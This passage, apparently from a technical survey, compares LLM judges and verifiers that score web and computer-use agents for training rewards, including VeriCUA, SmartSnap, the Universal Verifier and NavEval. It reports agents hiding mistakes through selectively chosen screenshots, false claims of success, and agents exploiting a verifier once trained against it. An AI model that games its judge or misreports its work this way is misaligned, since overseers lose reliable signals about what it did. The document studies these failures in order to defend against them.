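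ZeroGUI, a 2025 system for training agents that operate graphical interfaces, asks the judge several times and rewards an attempt only if every verdict is a pass. In AgentRewardBench, GPT-4o passed 13% of failures and 83% of successes as a judge. If three verdicts from such a judge were independent, all three would pass only 0.2% of failures and 57% of successes. For an agent that succeeds on 20% of attempts, fewer than 2% of the rewards would then go to failures.

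Repeated verdicts from the same model are far from independent, however. If a confident closing message misleads a model once, it will probably do so again, and code that overwhelms one copy of a judge will overwhelm all three. In *VeriCUA*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026) ran an ordinary judge ten times on each attempt in a set from several platforms. Compared with a single run, this raised accuracy from 82.2% to 83.5%, and from 57.4% to 58.5% on a harder subset. They do not describe this as a unanimous vote, but the small gain suggests that most errors recur from run to run. Voting should help more when the judges use different models or different evidence.

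SmartSnap, another recent system, makes the agent responsible for proving its success by selecting a few screenshots as evidence for the judge. After ordering a jacket, for instance, the agent might open the order history and submit a screenshot of that page. This gives the judge less to review and rewards the agent for checking its own work.

When the agent being scored chooses what the judge sees, it can leave out evidence of its mistakes, a problem that also worried WebGPT's developers. An agent that ordered two jackets by mistake could submit a close-up showing only one. The judge can reduce this risk by failing any attempt whose evidence doesn't show that every requirement was met, but this won't catch mistakes that the judge has no reason to check for.

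### Verifiers with few false passes

Judges have improved considerably since AgentRewardBench. Rosset and colleagues at Microsoft designed the Universal Verifier to catch unsupported claims. One model call turns the instruction into a list of separate requirements before any call receives the agent's attempt, so the agent's behaviour cannot influence the list. The verifier rates every screenshot's relevance to each requirement and examines the most relevant ones. It then scores the requirements, giving the screenshots priority over the agent's claims, and separately searches for side effects the user didn't request.

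The table compares it with WebJudge on two sets of attempts at web tasks by Fara-7B, a small Microsoft agent. The last column applies each judge's error rates to an agent that succeeds 20% of the time.

| Attempts | Judge | False-pass rate | Successes missed | False share of passes at 20% success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 140 on WebTailBench | WebJudge, o4-mini | 22% | 33% | 57% |
| | WebJudge, GPT-5.2 | 7% | 57% | 39% |
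| | Universal Verifier, GPT-5.2 | 1% | 32% | 6% |
| 106 on Online-Mind2Web | WebJudge, o4-mini | 40% | 12% | 65% |
| | WebJudge, GPT-5.2 | 26% | 29% | 59% |
| | Universal Verifier, GPT-5.2 | 8% | 31% | 32% |

With the stronger model, WebJudge was stricter but also rejected more successful attempts. The Universal Verifier did better with the same model, so its design accounts for much of the gain. Its false-pass rate was 1% on 140 attempts that the team had used while developing it, so the 8% rate on Online-Mind2Web is a fairer estimate. At 8%, nearly a third of rewards would go to failed attempts if the agent succeeded 20% of the time.

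The human labels are uncertain too. On the Online-Mind2Web attempts, annotators first judged without help, and the verifier rejected 62% of the attempts they considered successful. After reading the verifier's reasoning, they changed 16.6% of their verdicts, nearly always from success to failure, and the share it rejected fell to 35%. Rosset and colleagues believe that the annotators had overlooked real failures. Some annotators may also have deferred to a detailed explanation.

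The verifier gives a second score for how well the agent carried out the task. An agent that finds the right product but is stopped by a login wall fails on the outcome but can still get full marks on this second score. Live websites often block agents, so using this score could keep training from penalizing good work. It could also teach agents that a login wall is an acceptable place to stop.

WebJudge looks much better in other tests. *An Illusion of Progress* reports that WebJudge with o4-mini agreed with people 85.7% of the time. *StructAgent* (2026) reports 86.0% agreement on 150 attempts for a similar judge built on Qwen3.5-27B, with 7 false passes and 14 false fails. The 7 false passes are 4.7% of all attempts, so they must be a higher percentage of the failed attempts. The agents and the standards for success differ between these tests, which may explain much of the contrast with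 the 40% in the table.

Developers can also give a judge evidence that the agent does not write. *WebRetriever* (2026) describes NavEval, which combines a language model with rules and a log of the requests that the browser sent to the website. If the agent was supposed to filter hotels by price, the log can show whether the website received that filter, even when the screenshot is unclear. Developers can collect this log on live websites because they control the browser. NavEval's judgments matched people's on 97.0% of the Online-Mind2Web attempts, compared with 87.0% for WebJudge with o4-mini. NavEval used a different model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the log may not explain the whole difference.

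VeriCUA goes further and inspects the machine after the agent stops. It works in four steps:

1. It looks around the machine to learn which apps, folders and databases exist.
2. It turns the instruction into a list of requirements.
3. It checks the requirements by taking screenshots, reading files or querying databases, and uses each result to choose the next check.
4. Fixed rules combine the results. The agent's own claims can never establish that it met a requirement. If the evidence is insufficient, the verifier abstains.

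In tests by Sun and colleagues, the verifier's false-pass rates were 7.7% on phone tasks, 13.9% on desktop tasks and 5.4% on scientific software, compared with 15.4%, 27.9% and 24.8% for an ordinary judge using the same model. It also rejected about 80% of the agents' false reports of success. However, it abstained on 18% to 30% of the attempts, and these rates count an abstention as a fail. In training, a developer could leave those attempts out instead, so that the agent isn't penalised for work the verifier couldn't check.

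VeriCUA's web results are much weaker. Sun and colleagues tested it only on recordings of WebArena attempts, where it could examine the saved pages but not open new ones. Its accuracy was 82.7%, barely above the 81.3% of the best competing judge. On 23% of the attempts, it could not determine whether the agent had completed the task and used an ordinary judge's verdict instead.

On a live shopping site, a verifier could also log in to the user's account after the agent stops and open the order history, which would show a second jacket whether or not the agent mentioned it. The verifier still couldn't read the shop's database, and it would have to avoid changing anything while checking.

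Neither VeriCUA nor the Universal Verifier has been tested on an agent trained with it as the reward. Sun and colleagues tested attempts by general-purpose models, and Fara-7B is older than the verifier that scored it. Gaia2's first verifier failed only after an agent was trained against it. A developer could check for the same failure on the web by training an agent with one of these verifiers as the reward, then having people review a random sample of the attempts the verifier passed late in training.
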